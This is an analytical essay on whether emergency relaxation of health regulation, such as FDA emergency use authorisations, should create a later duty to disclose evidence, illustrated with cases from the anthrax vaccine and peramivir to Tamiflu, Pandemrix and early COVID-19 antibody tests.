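# Should relaxing health regulation in an emergency create a duty to disclose later? The COVID-19 case

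## Emergency permission and later disclosure: the terms of the question

On 1 May 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let hospitals treat severe COVID-19 with remdesivir, an antiviral drug it had never approved. The report of the US government's trial of the drug came out on 22 May (NIH, *Peer-reviewed data shows remdesivir for COVID-19 improves time to recovery*, 2020). Before that report appeared, Aronson, Ferner and Nunan wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of remdesivir by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020) that they could not comment on whether the FDA had decided rightly, because they did not know what evidence it had received.

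The FDA gave remdesivir ordinary approval that October, but its earlier emergency use still raises a question. When a government lets people use a health product with fewer checks than usual, does anyone have a duty to tell the public afterwards what the missing checks would have shown?

During the pandemic, governments relaxed their rules on diagnostic tests, ventilators, prediction software, vaccines and patients' records. A *relaxation* here means any official act that lets a product or a use of data go ahead with fewer checks than the ordinary rules require. The main American instrument was the emergency use authorisation (EUA), which dates from 2004 and permits the use of unapproved products in a declared emergency. Before COVID-19, the FDA had issued just over 20 EUAs. By October 2021 it had issued more than 500 for COVID-19, according to the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's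 Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), the proceedings of a workshop at which the officials in charge reviewed their own work.

### What ordinary review demands, and what it makes public

A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective, normally through clinical trials. FDA staff write their own assessment of what the company submits, and the agency publishes this assessment as the *review document*. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to post a summary review within 48 hours of approving a drug, or later if it has to redact passages. If the active ingredient is new, the FDA must also post the full "action package" within 30 days. The summary must record disagreements among the reviewers and with the company, and how the agency resolved them. The published documents omit trade secrets, confidential commercial information, and most of the company's own data. Outsiders can obtain the company's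 data on request only in particular circumstances, such as when the company has given up on the application or a generic copy could enter the market.

Devices take one of two routes to market. High-risk ones need premarket approval, for which the maker submits evidence giving "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. When the FDA approves the device, it must by law publish a summary of that evidence, and it tells its reviewers in the *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template* to cover negative as well as positive findings. The other route is cheaper and quicker. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* explains that the maker shows its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without clinical data. The FDA keeps public databases for both routes, and its *CDRH Transparency* page links to decision summaries for diagnostic tests going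 back to 2003.

Checks on the use of patient data are less uniform. Different bodies enforce limits on who may hold identifiable records, for what purpose and with whose consent. For example, federal rules require the FDA to use competition to award contracts to outside organisations that analyse drug-safety data. These contracts must forbid any use that breaches health-privacy regulations and require the organisations to return or destroy the data when the contract ends. Such checks set terms for using the data but do not assess the quality of the analysis.

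Ordinary approval can also rest on limited evidence. Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023), in *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, found that a single trial justified approval for 19 of that year's 46 novel drugs. A device that enters the market by equivalence to an existing one may have no clinical evidence to publish. If emergency products had to disclose as much as ordinary ones, manufacturers would therefore have to disclose a lot about a new drug but rather little about many devices.

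### Four kinds of relaxation

Under an EUA, the FDA still examines the product but can authorize it on less evidence. It does not require the full demonstration of effectiveness needed for ordinary approval, the results of which FDA reviewers see first and the public sees soon afterwards in the action package. An EUA also relaxes some smaller checks. According to *Role of CTSA institutes and academic medical centers in facilitating preapproval access*, treatment under an EUA needs no review by an ethics board, and the patient gets a fact sheet instead of a written consent form. The FDA may also waive its rules on manufacturing quality.

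*Enforcement discretion* goes further. The regulator announces that it will not act against products that lack the required permission. Early in the pandemic the FDA did this for certain COVID-19 tests, which makers could sell after notifying the agency and certifying the tests themselves. Without the agency's review, no outsider sees the maker's data before patients rely on the test results. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, acknowledged at the National Academies workshop that poor tests had reached the market under this policy, and said that tests should not get there "sight unseen".

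Governments also waived limits on sharing patient data. Ordinarily, patients (where the rules require their consent) or a board or official acting on their behalf would ask whether the recipient needs the records for the stated purpose. A waiver removes that check, so the people who used to make it no longer learn the answer. The wider public often never knew it. A patient who takes an unapproved drug at least knows about the drug, but someone whose records have moved to a new database may notice nothing and, without later disclosure, may have no way of learning that anyone relaxed a rule.

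Public bodies also awarded contracts without competition. A tender compares offers on price and quality, and the buyer, the losing bidders and the auditors each see some of the result. The public sees the *contract award notice*, which the buyer must publish within a set time. A government can waive the tender but still require the notice. In that case the duty to disclose still applies, and the remaining question is whether the buyer complied.

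Speed alone does not count as a relaxation. A representative of Switzerland's regulator told the same workshop that the country never considered emergency authorisation for vaccines and instead accelerated its existing procedure. The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation is an intermediate case, because the company may apply with less comprehensive data than usual but has to supply more later.

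### The conditions for an EUA

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* contains the conditions. In order, they are:

1. The health secretary has declared that circumstances justify emergency authorisations.
2. The agent behind the emergency, in this case a virus, can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
3. The scientific evidence, taken as a whole, gives reasonable grounds for thinking that the product "may be effective" against that disease, whether as a test, a treatment or a means of prevention.
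4. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
5. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative. (An approved product in short supply does not count as available.)

The main difference from ordinary review is the standard that a product "may be effective". The FDA's guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), describes this as a lower level of evidence than approval requires. Premarket approval of a device requires reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, while an EUA requires a reasonable belief that it may be effective, with safety considered only in weighing its benefits against its risks. The statute mentions well-controlled trials only "if available", and the guidance allows for evidence from animals and laboratory experiments.

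The FDA has applied this phrase to very different amounts of evidence. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccine and Therapeutic Efforts*, a November 2020 report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the first four EUAs for COVID-19 treatments. For remdesivir, the FDA cited a randomised, placebo-controlled trial. For hydroxychloroquine, a drug already used for lupus, it cited no clinical trial data. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who headed the FDA's drug centre, later defended that decision on the grounds that patients were dying and no treatment was in sight. For vaccines, which are given to healthy people, the FDA asked for far more evidence under the same legal test. It wanted data from large, final-stage (phase 3) trials, a reduction of at least 50 per cent in infection or serious illness, and a median of two months' follow-up. A licence usually requires six months of safety data.

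The evidence behind EUAs varies so much from product to product that a doctor can infer very little about its strength from the authorization alone. The GAO concluded that this variation makes it especially important for the FDA to publish the evidence every time.

The EUA declaration, first on the list, and the better-known public health emergency declaration rest on different laws, as the FDA's *FAQs* on the end of the emergency explain. A public health emergency declaration lets the health department make grants, sign contracts and support investigations, but it does not let the FDA issue EUAs. It lapses after 90 days unless the secretary renews it, and the one for COVID-19 ran from January 2020 to 11 May 2023. An EUA declaration generally lasts until the secretary ends it. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page lists four for COVID-19, covering tests, respirators, other devices,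 and drugs and biological products. A product can therefore stay on sale on emergency evidence for years after the emergency, in the everyday sense, is over, and later disclosure can come very late.

### What the word "transparency" runs together

Nearly everyone at the 2021 workshop favoured transparency, but the word covers several separate questions, and an authority can do well on one while failing another.

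*Reporting to the regulator* means giving information to an authority that need not publish it. The EUA statute contains many provisions for such reporting. For an unapproved product, the FDA must, as far as the emergency allows, set conditions on record-keeping and on the monitoring and reporting of adverse events. It may also require the collection of safety and effectiveness data during the authorisation and for a reasonable time after. Once an authorisation has run for more than a year, the health secretary must explain in writing the obstacles to ordinary approval, but the explanation goes to the company.

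The public is entitled to less. Doctors and patients must be told of the significant known benefits and risks, and of how much remains unknown. The FDA must state its conclusions in the authorisation and, where practicable, assess the evidence. It must also publish a notice with its reasons, which "may include" a summary of the data, but Congress did not require one. Under the U.S. Code, such a summary counts as a disclosure authorised by law, so officials who publish one do not violate the federal ban on revealing trade secrets.

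It also matters who discloses, because the company has the trial data, the regulator has its review, and the public buyer has the contract. Cavazzoni told the National Academies workshop that the law restricts what the FDA may communicate and that negotiating confidentiality with companies can delay its reviews. She said she would welcome wider powers, including over requests the agency turns down. Nicole Lurie, of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, wanted the FDA to require companies to agree to full transparency, which would make disclosure a condition of permission. Murray Lumpkin of the Gates Foundation was thinking of regulators in poorer countries, who rely on FDA decisions and need the unredacted documents to see which version of a product the agency allowed and why.

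Disclosure can cover the evidence for a product, the terms of its supply, or its results in use. The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020) gave accuracy figures for the emergency use of CLEWICU, software that predicts which intensive-care patients will deteriorate. The model for respiratory failure caught a little over half the cases (a sensitivity of 53.7 per cent), and only 4.7 per cent of its alerts were correct. These figures are evidence about the product, but they don't cover how the alerts performed once hospitals were relying on them (results in use), or what the hospitals paid and what data they handed over (terms).

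The timing of a disclosure affects how people can use it. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine on 28 March 2020, but the GAO found that details of the supporting evidence came out only on 15 June, in a memo attached to the letter revoking the authorisation. For convalescent plasma, which is plasma from recovered patients, the FDA released its decision memo with the authorisation in August. Doctors can use a memo released on the first day, but if it comes out with the revocation, it still has value only for people who want to judge the FDA.

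Finally, disclosure may be voluntary or required by a rule. On 17 November 2020 the FDA announced that it would publish its scientific reviews of EUAs for drugs and vaccines. *CDER and CBER Announce Additional Steps to Increase Emergency Use Authorization Transparency* (FDA, 2020) gives the purpose as promoting public confidence. This was a voluntary commitment, which an agency can withdraw without asking Congress. Here, *disclosure duty* means a binding requirement to disclose.

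### Parity and surplus

Suppose there ought to be such a duty. How much should it cover?

A *parity duty* would require whoever grants or benefits from the relaxation to publish what ordinary approval would have made public. This is roughly the GAO's position. In its report's summary, the GAO complained that the FDA did not uniformly disclose its reviews for EUAs "as it does for approvals". The FDA applied the same standard in its November announcement, promising to act consistently with its "longstanding practice" for approved drugs, with the usual right to redact trade secrets (quoted in Oakes 2020, *FDA commits to data transparency in COVID EUAs*).

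A *surplus duty* would require more than that, because officials checked less. Edmonds, MacGregor and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency too little, too late*, make the case for Canada, where the health minister had issued temporary orders that sped up trials and sales. They note that faster access had brought no matching increase in openness, and they want disclosure to begin during the trials and continue for as long as the product is in use. It would include trial protocols, template consent forms and correspondence between companies and the regulator, none of which a patient would expect to see in normal times. Part of their reasoning is that without the protocol, outsiders cannot judge, while a vaccine trial can still be changed, whether its 30,000 participants are enough to detect an effect on hospital admissions.

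Parity is the more modest demand and the easier one to defend, since it requires only that an emergency not deprive the public of information it would otherwise have had. But a parity duty is measured against ordinary disclosure, so it shrinks if ordinary disclosure shrinks. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19*, for example, criticises the FDA for replacing individual scientific reviews, which often contained conflicting readings of the evidence, with a single integrated review.

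Parity also has little to offer where the relaxation removed the review itself, because there is then no review document to publish. Edmonds and colleagues noted a similar problem in Canada, where the regulator had approved remdesivir before the company supplied the *clinical study reports*, the full accounts of its COVID-19 trials, and so might have little to share. In the 2022 mpox outbreak, the FDA published lists of laboratories that had notified it of their own tests, "to promote transparency", but stated that it had not reviewed the laboratories' validation. Patients can learn from such a list that the agency has not checked a test, but not whether the test works. A duty to tell them that would require someone to carry out the missing evaluation afterwards and publish it, which would cost much more than posting an existing file.

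## Before COVID-19: what earlier emergency products had to disclose

Congress designed the EUA for bioterrorism. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the government wanted to stockpile vaccines and antidotes that nobody had fully tested, and needed a legal way to distribute them. The first version, from November 2003, covered only military emergencies, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 extended it to domestic and public health emergencies and came with $5.6 billion for vaccines and stockpiles, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*. In 2005 Congress added the PREP Act, which protects makers and providers of emergency products from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This also limits disclosure, because lawsuits are one way company documents reach the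 public.

In the late 1980s, Anthony Fauci of the National Institutes of Health proposed giving AIDS patients an untested drug, ddI, while its trials continued. Some health officials objected that patients who could get the drug anyway would have less reason to join a trial. If they were right, allowing early access in an emergency can reduce the evidence available to disclose later, however strict the disclosure duty.

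### What section 564 requires

Section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which contains the EUA power, requires the health secretary to "promptly publish" a notice of each authorisation, termination or revocation, with reasons. The reasons "may include" a data summary, the only optional part.

Even the compulsory part is hard to enforce. The section sets no number of days for "promptly", and it commits actions under it to agency discretion, which in American law usually keeps courts from reviewing them. Someone who thought the published reasons were inadequate would have trouble suing.

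Until December 2022, the permission to summarise data was also narrower. It explicitly covered only data from applications to test unapproved products in people or animals. Congress then added data from EUA requests and applications for ordinary approval, along with the clause protecting officials who publish such summaries. So for most of the pandemic, the FDA had less explicit legal authority and protection for publishing evidence than it does now.

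### Anthrax vaccine, 2005

The FDA issued its first emergency use authorization (EUA) on 27 January 2005, to let the Defense Department vaccinate troops against anthrax. The case was unusual because the vaccine had been licensed since 1970. Six people had sued to stop the military's vaccination programme, and in October 2004 a federal court threw out the FDA's order confirming the vaccine as safe and effective, and told the agency to consult the public before deciding again. The EUA mainly bypassed this consultation. The FDA wrote to the Defense Department that it would not have considered the use unapproved if the court had not ruled as it did.

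Six days later, the public could read the agency's whole letter, including the studies it relied on, in FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Anthrax Vaccine Adsorbed* (2005). In the main study, a controlled trial in mill workers from 1955 to 1959, the vaccine was 92.5 per cent effective, with a lower confidence limit of 65 per cent. A careful reader could also find weaknesses in the evidence. The trial had used an earlier version of the vaccine, and the 92.5 per cent figure combined skin anthrax with the inhaled form that worried the military. The safety evidence came mostly from about 7,000 people vaccinated between 1967 and 1971.

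The Defense Department had to enter each recipient's name and vaccination date in medical records, give the FDA access to those records, and encourage people to report side effects to the national vaccine database. It also planned to follow recipients' health through military data, but the FDA expressly left this out of the conditions. The most important disclosure for the troops was probably a line in a brochure telling them they could refuse the vaccine without punishment.

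The authorisation was to last six months. In August the FDA extended it indefinitely, as FDAnews' *FDA Extends Emergency-Use Authorization for Anthrax Vaccine* (2005) reported. In December, less than a year after the authorisation, the agency completed the skipped step of the ordinary process by issuing a final order on the vaccine, *Biological Products; Bacterial Vaccines and Toxoids; Implementation of Efficacy Review* (2005).

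In its first notice, the FDA warned that it might not always provide as much information, because some emergencies might leave no time to prepare anything beyond the letter and the notice. But lack of time can't explain the missing detail in FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19* (2026). This January 2026 notice covers tests authorised over the previous seventeen months, plus one from June 2024 that the agency had left out of an earlier list. Its reasons for each test are in a footnote that repeats the statutory criteria and includes no studies or figures. The FDA didn't hide the evidence, since the letters were on its website. Still, under the same law that produced the anthrax notice, repeating the criteria counts as an explanation.

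### Peramivir, 2009

The FDA issued 22 EUAs during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, by FDLI's count, including some for medical equipment and for approved drugs past their expiry dates. One EUA covered peramivir, an unapproved antiviral that doctors gave by drip to hospital patients who could not take Tamiflu by mouth or inhale Relenza, or whom those drugs were not helping. The FDA authorised it on 23 October 2009 at the request of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Doctors could then get it within 24 hours, compared with 48 to 72 hours under the previous route for unapproved drugs, according to CIDRAP News' *Emergency authorization for peramivir draws fast response* (2009).

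The FDA waived ordinary approval for peramivir, along with its rules on storage temperature for up to 90 days of shipping and holding. The *Amended Authorization of Emergency Use of the Antiviral Product Peramivir* (2010), published in the Federal Register, lists the reporting conditions the agency then imposed. The CDC had to keep records of lot numbers and deliveries and tell the FDA every week which hospitals had received the drug. Hospitals had to record its receipt and use and hand over the records on request. Doctors had to report every medication error and certain serious adverse events within seven days. All of this information went to the two agencies, and no condition required either to publish it.

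Doctors did get a frank account of the evidence. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Peramivir IV Fact Sheet for Health Care Providers* (2009) told them that nobody had established that the drug worked in hospitalised patients, the only people allowed to have it. A single dose had worked better than placebo in adults with uncomplicated influenza. Four other trials, one of them in hospitalised patients, had found no significant difference between peramivir and either placebo or oseltamivir (Tamiflu). In trials, only 33 adults had received roughly the authorised daily dose for five days or more, and no children had received the drug at all.

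The first formal notice appeared ten days after the authorisation. In November the FDA amended the letter to clarify doses for patients with severe kidney disease. The new fact sheet was dated the same day as the amendment, but formal notice of the change appeared five months later.

The drug's emergency use produced disappointing evidence. CIDRAP News' *Impact of IV peramivir use in 2009 pandemic unclear* (2012) summarises two government studies published nearly two years after the EUA ended. The CDC had sent the drug to 563 hospitals and estimated that at least 1,274 patients received it. When it surveyed the doctors, only 12 per cent replied, with data on 127 patients, of whom 30 had died by the end of treatment. The FDA had 369 adverse event reports, but could link only rashes to the drug with any confidence because the patients were already so ill. Neither study had an untreated comparison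 group, so neither could show whether peramivir had saved anyone.

Andrew Pavia, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Utah, praised the speed of delivery in a commentary on the studies. He also wrote that the EUA mechanism "was not designed for prospective data gathering", and suggested sending data forms out with the drug. California came closer to a usable comparison because it had required reports of every critical or fatal H1N1 case since April 2009, before the EUA existed. *Use of Intravenous Peramivir for Treatment of Severe Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09* could therefore compare 57 patients who received peramivir with 1,627 others. Even that comparison is unreliable, because doctors tended to reserve the drug for patients whom other treatments had failed.

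A randomised trial gave better evidence. Among 398 hospitalised patients, those who received peramivir for five days recovered no faster than those on placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch reported after the FDA approved the drug in December 2014. Both groups could also take other antivirals, so the trial mainly tested what peramivir adds to them. The FDA approved peramivir only for uncomplicated influenza. BioCryst Pharmaceuticals, the maker, had to give the hospital study its own heading in the label, so ordinary review made the negative result available to every prescriber five years after the emergency use.

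The peramivir case suggests that a duty to publish results would have achieved little by itself. The agencies did publish, but they had little to report because nobody had planned the data collection. Congress partly addressed this in 2013 by allowing the FDA to require data on safety and effectiveness for a reasonable time after an authorisation ends. Previously, the FDA could require such data only while the authorisation was in effect. Congress did not require the agency to use the new power or to publish the data.

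### Tests for H7N9, MERS, Ebola and Zika

Two other changes in the 2013 amendments matter more for any duty of later disclosure. Congress removed the rule that an EUA declaration lapsed after a year unless the health secretary renewed it, and it let the secretary act on a "significant potential" for an emergency. The FDA soon began to authorise tests for viruses that had caused few or no American cases.

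For each test, the FDA waived ordinary clearance and published the letter of authorisation, a notice, and the fact sheet or instructions. In the agency's online table of EUAs, the entries for these four viruses have no column for a review document, although the entry for the 2022 mpox vaccine does. The table still listed 27 of the tests as current in July 2026. The agency encouraged laboratories using Zika tests to report performance problems, again directly to the regulator.

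| Virus | EUA declaration | Oldest EUA still listed | EUAs still listed, July 2026 | Tests listed with ordinary permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H7N9 influenza | April 2013 | April 2013 | 3 | None |
| MERS | May 2013 | June 2013 | 2 | None |
| Ebola | August 2014 | August 2014 | 8 | 1 (October 2019) |
| Zika | February 2016 | February 2016 | 14 | 4 (May 2019 to June 2020) |

The OraQuick rapid test is the only Ebola test with ordinary permission. The FDA allowed it onto the market in October 2019 as a new type of low-to-moderate-risk device, and set criteria for showing accuracy that later makers of such tests must also meet. Four Zika tests also moved from emergency to ordinary permission. So the change is possible, but a maker has to want it, and makers can't earn much from a test for a disease that hardly occurs in the United States.

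If the law had required each maker to publish its full evidence when the emergency ended, the CDC would still not have had to do so for its H7N9 test thirteen years after the test was authorised in April 2013. In July 2024 the health secretary widened the underlying finding from H7N9 to pandemic influenza viruses in general, and the widened finding also supports the old authorisations. The delay may have done little harm, as few people have needed the test. But if the virus arrives, many will depend on the test at once, and outsiders will want to have examined the evidence beforehand.

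A duty of this kind therefore needs a deadline counted from the authorisation. The statute already contains a suitable one. The 2013 amendments also require the health secretary to write to the company about the obstacles to approval once an EUA has run for more than a year. Publishing that letter, with the evidence so far, would be a small change.

### Tamiflu: the reports behind an approved drug

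The best-known fight over undisclosed trial evidence concerned a drug with ordinary approval. Governments stockpiled Tamiflu (oseltamivir), made by the Swiss company Roche, against an influenza pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). The purchases made sense if the drug kept people out of hospital. Much of the case that it did rested on a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues, *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations*, which pooled ten company trials and found that the drug cut hospital admissions by more than half.

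In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out to Cochrane, a research network that reviews medical evidence, that eight of the ten trials had never been published in full in a journal. Cochrane's review had relied on the pooled figures. When its reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked for the data, Roche offered to share it only if they signed a confidentiality agreement and kept the agreement itself secret. The reviewers refused, and that December the *BMJ* published their updated review without the pooled analysis. Roche promised to release the full study reports but then sent only the opening parts of ten of them.

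The reviewers next tried the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which had loosened its rules on access in 2010 after the European Ombudsman criticised it over reports on two slimming drugs. The EMA sent thousands of pages, but its files were incomplete. The *BMJ* kept up a public campaign, and in 2013 Roche gave the reviewers the full clinical study reports without conditions. This took about four years, and no law required the company to publish the reports at any point in that time.

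The clinical study reports showed how the trials had defined their outcomes. "Pneumonia", for instance, often meant that a patient had reported having it, with no X-ray to confirm it. The reports also included harms that the journal articles had left out. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (2012), Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar wrote that the articles on two major trials mentioned no serious adverse events related to the drug, while the corresponding reports listed some that investigators had considered possibly related.

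In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson and colleagues analysed the full reports of 20 oseltamivir trials. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. They found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Nausea and vomiting were more common on the drug. People who took it to prevent influenza had fewer symptomatic cases but more psychiatric symptoms.

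This did not settle whether the drug reduced hospital admissions. Dobson and colleagues, in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (2015), analysed individual patient data in a study that Roche helped to fund, and again found fewer admissions among patients with confirmed influenza. Jefferson's team had analysed everyone in the trials, reasoning that doctors often treat patients without knowing whether they have influenza, while Dobson's finding concerned only confirmed cases. Admissions were rare in both analyses. The release of the reports gave both sides shared evidence to argue from, and governments had much less than that when they bought the drug.

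Tamiflu is a difficult case for parity, because a parity duty would have left Roche's clinical study reports unpublished. Neither the FDA nor the EMA routinely published such reports when it approved a drug. Parity would still have protected the regulators' own conclusions, which were also valuable. The FDA had long required Tamiflu's American label to state that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. That warning was public while governments were buying the drug, but it seems to have had little influence on them. In 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing clinical reports itself, which it later applied, with special measures, to COVID-19 products.

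### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

When regulators authorized Pandemrix, the important evidence about it did not yet exist. The British company GSK made this vaccine against the 2009 influenza, using an adjuvant, AS03, to strengthen the immune response. To save time, the European Union had approved a model version in 2008 based on a different influenza strain. In September 2009 it let GSK switch to the new strain with only limited clinical data on the resulting vaccine. About 30 million people in Europe received it.

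The EMA required GSK to send frequent safety reports and follow some 9,000 vaccinated people, and the agency published regular summaries of suspected side effects. This was fairly open by the standards of the American influenza EUAs. But a study of 9,000 people is too small to reliably detect a very rare harm. If a vaccine causes one extra case of a disease per 16,000 people vaccinated, a study of that size will find about half an extra case on average.

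Doctors in Sweden and Finland noticed the problem first, when they began to see children and teenagers with sudden narcolepsy, a lasting disorder in which people fall asleep uncontrollably. The Swedish regulator made the reports public on 18 August 2010. Finland suspended the vaccine within a week, and the EMA opened a review. The World Health Organization had declared the pandemic over on 10 August, so a duty to disclose that ended with the emergency would have ended eight days before the first public warning.

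Finland could measure the risk because it had national registers of vaccinations and hospital diagnoses, which Nohynek and colleagues linked in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence of Childhood Narcolepsy in Finland* (2012). Vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 developed narcolepsy at nearly 13 times the rate of unvaccinated people, which meant roughly one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated. The main analysis stopped in mid-August 2010, before news reports could send worried parents of vaccinated children to the doctor. *Risk of narcolepsy in children and young people receiving AS03 adjuvanted pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza vaccine* (Miller and colleagues, 2013) also found a large increase in England, where fewer children had received the vaccine. By July 2011 the EMA had already advised against using Pandemrix in people under 20 unless they needed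 protection and no seasonal vaccine was available.

Public bodies published interim findings on this part of the story within months, but GSK's own safety reports emerged much later, through a lawsuit in Ireland. Peter Doshi described them in the *BMJ* in *Pandemrix vaccine: why was the public not told of early warning signs?* (2018). From December 2009, the company's figures had shown several times as many reports of serious adverse events per million doses for Pandemrix as for a similar GSK vaccine made in Canada. Such counts are poor evidence of cause, since countries differ in how readily doctors report, and they gave no specific warning of narcolepsy. Publishing them might have frightened people away from a vaccine during a pandemic, or it might have prompted someone to look more closely while children were still being vaccinated. Outsiders needed a lawsuit to question the figures, and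 in the United States the PREP Act would block most such lawsuits over an emergency vaccine.

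## Tests sold before review, 2020 to 2021

In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests in the United States without sending the agency any evidence, whereas regulators had looked at the evidence for peramivir and Pandemrix before anyone received them. An antibody test, also called a serology test, detects antibodies in the blood, which the immune system makes in response to a virus. It can suggest a past infection but is a poor guide to a current one, because antibodies take about a week to form. To check for a current infection, doctors use a diagnostic test, which detects the virus itself.

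### The shortage

The CDC designed the first American diagnostic test, and the FDA authorised it on 4 February 2020, a day after receiving the full application. Within a week, public health laboratories reported that part of the kit did not work. An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories later that month traced the fault to contamination during manufacturing. No other test had permission until 29 February. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), the FDA had assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were using the CDC's test until it learned on 21 February that only seven were.

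The laboratories' association then asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests, and the FDA refused. Gibbs and Javitt (2021), in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System*, blame this policy for the loss of several crucial weeks. Both are lawyers who represent laboratories and test makers, but it is hard to dismiss their complaint that the agency was insisting on EUAs before it had published any guidance on how to get one for a COVID-19 test. On 29 February the FDA relented and let laboratories certified for complex work start testing patients once they had validated a test and notified the agency. They then had 15 business days to apply for an EUA.

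Nobody knew how far the virus had spread, because some infected people reportedly had no symptoms. Many people who fell ill in March could not get a diagnostic test, so only a later antibody test, done on a blood sample, could show whether they had had COVID-19. The FDA had too few reviewers to review every test and chose to use them on diagnostic tests. Doctors had seldom relied on antibody tests in earlier outbreaks, so officials expected researchers to be the main users and thought a bad test would do limited harm. The decision was reasonable given what officials knew in mid-March.

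### What a maker had to do

The FDA's *Policy for Diagnostic Tests for Coronavirus Disease-2019 during the Public Health Emergency* (2020), issued on 16 March, set three conditions for selling an antibody test without an EUA.

1. **Validate the test.** The FDA recommended that makers check whether the test reacted to other viruses, whether it could tell classes of antibody apart, and whether it gave the right answer for patients with confirmed COVID-19. It set no minimum number of samples and no pass mark. For diagnostic tests that detect the virus's genes, it suggested at least 30 positive and 30 negative samples and a pass mark of 95 per cent or more.
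2. **Notify the FDA.** The maker had to tell the agency about the test but did not have to send the results of the validation.
3. **Label the results.** Each patient's test report had to include warnings that the FDA had not reviewed the test, that a negative result did not rule out infection, that nobody should diagnose COVID-19 from the result alone, and that another coronavirus could cause a positive.

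The FDA did not check whether the validation had taken place or what the results were. The warnings appeared on test reports, so they reached doctors and patients only after someone had bought and used the test. A buyer could see the seller's advertising and, on the FDA's website, a list of the companies that had notified the agency.

In the same document, the FDA asked for more from the developers of diagnostic tests.

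| | Laboratories' own diagnostic tests | Diagnostic kits for sale | Antibody tests without an EUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUA request | Within 15 business days | Within 15 business days | Not expected |
| Performance data on the developer's website | No | Yes | No |
| If the test proved inadequate | Stop testing and correct earlier reports | Suspend distribution and recall the kits | No provision |

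The FDA wrote that it wanted kit makers to post their data because transparency could "help mitigate potential adverse impacts from a poorly designed test" by helping buyers make better decisions. That argument is stronger for antibody tests, since the FDA planned to review the diagnostic kits within weeks but did not plan to review the antibody tests at all. The FDA said it treated antibody tests more lightly because they were simpler and only identified antibodies. That might justify skipping the review, but it doesn't explain why a maker with validation data should not have to show it to customers.

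In May, Shah and Shuren wrote in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the FDA had intended to limit the tests to laboratories certified for complex work and to sites covered by those laboratories' certificates. But at a public briefing on 25 March, an official had told makers that validated antibody tests could go to various kinds of laboratory, "not necessarily only high complexity", and to the point of care. When a caller asked whether a doctor with a more basic certificate could buy the tests, Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's diagnostics office, said that this sounded correct and invited the caller to write in (transcript in FDA 2020). A maker who relied on the briefing could therefore have sold tests to doctors who had no legal right to run them.

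### From 12 sellers to 164

On the evening before that briefing, the FDA had notifications from 12 antibody test developers. Fierce Biotech reported that 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the agency by the end of March. By the end of April, there were 164. Some were established diagnostics companies. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) reports that others had previously sold products such as scar lotion. One company, Bodysphere, falsely announced that it had an EUA, and journalists reported its test as a breakthrough before the FDA denied the claim.

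West and colleagues think the FDA's list made matters worse because purchasers took a listing as a kind of approval. The agency published the list in good faith, but neither it nor the agency's later mpox lists showed whether a test worked.

On 31 March, 113 members of Congress urged the government to distribute antibody tests quickly so that people could prove they were immune and go back to work, a use the FDA had not planned for. Nobody yet knew whether antibodies protected people, or for how long. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) notes that the administration also required insurers to cover the tests at no cost to patients.

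The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests in the mistaken belief that they would help diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97 per cent, meaning that 97 of every 100 uninfected people would correctly test negative. West and colleagues put the true figure close to 20 per cent, so about 80 of every 100 uninfected people would have tested positive. Governments with far more expertise also bought faulty tests. Britain bought millions of antibody tests that failed when Oxford University checked them, and Spain returned a defective batch and received a replacement that was also defective.

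### The reversal of 4 May

A House subcommittee began asking about fraud in early April, and the manufacturers it contacted ignored its requests. In mid-April the FDA warned doctors about misuse of antibody tests. On 4 May it gave commercial manufacturers 10 business days to apply for an EUA and submit their validation data, and said it would publish the names of those that did not. It also set performance thresholds for the first time. A test generally had to give a positive result for at least 90 per cent of people with antibodies and a negative result for at least 95 per cent of people without them.

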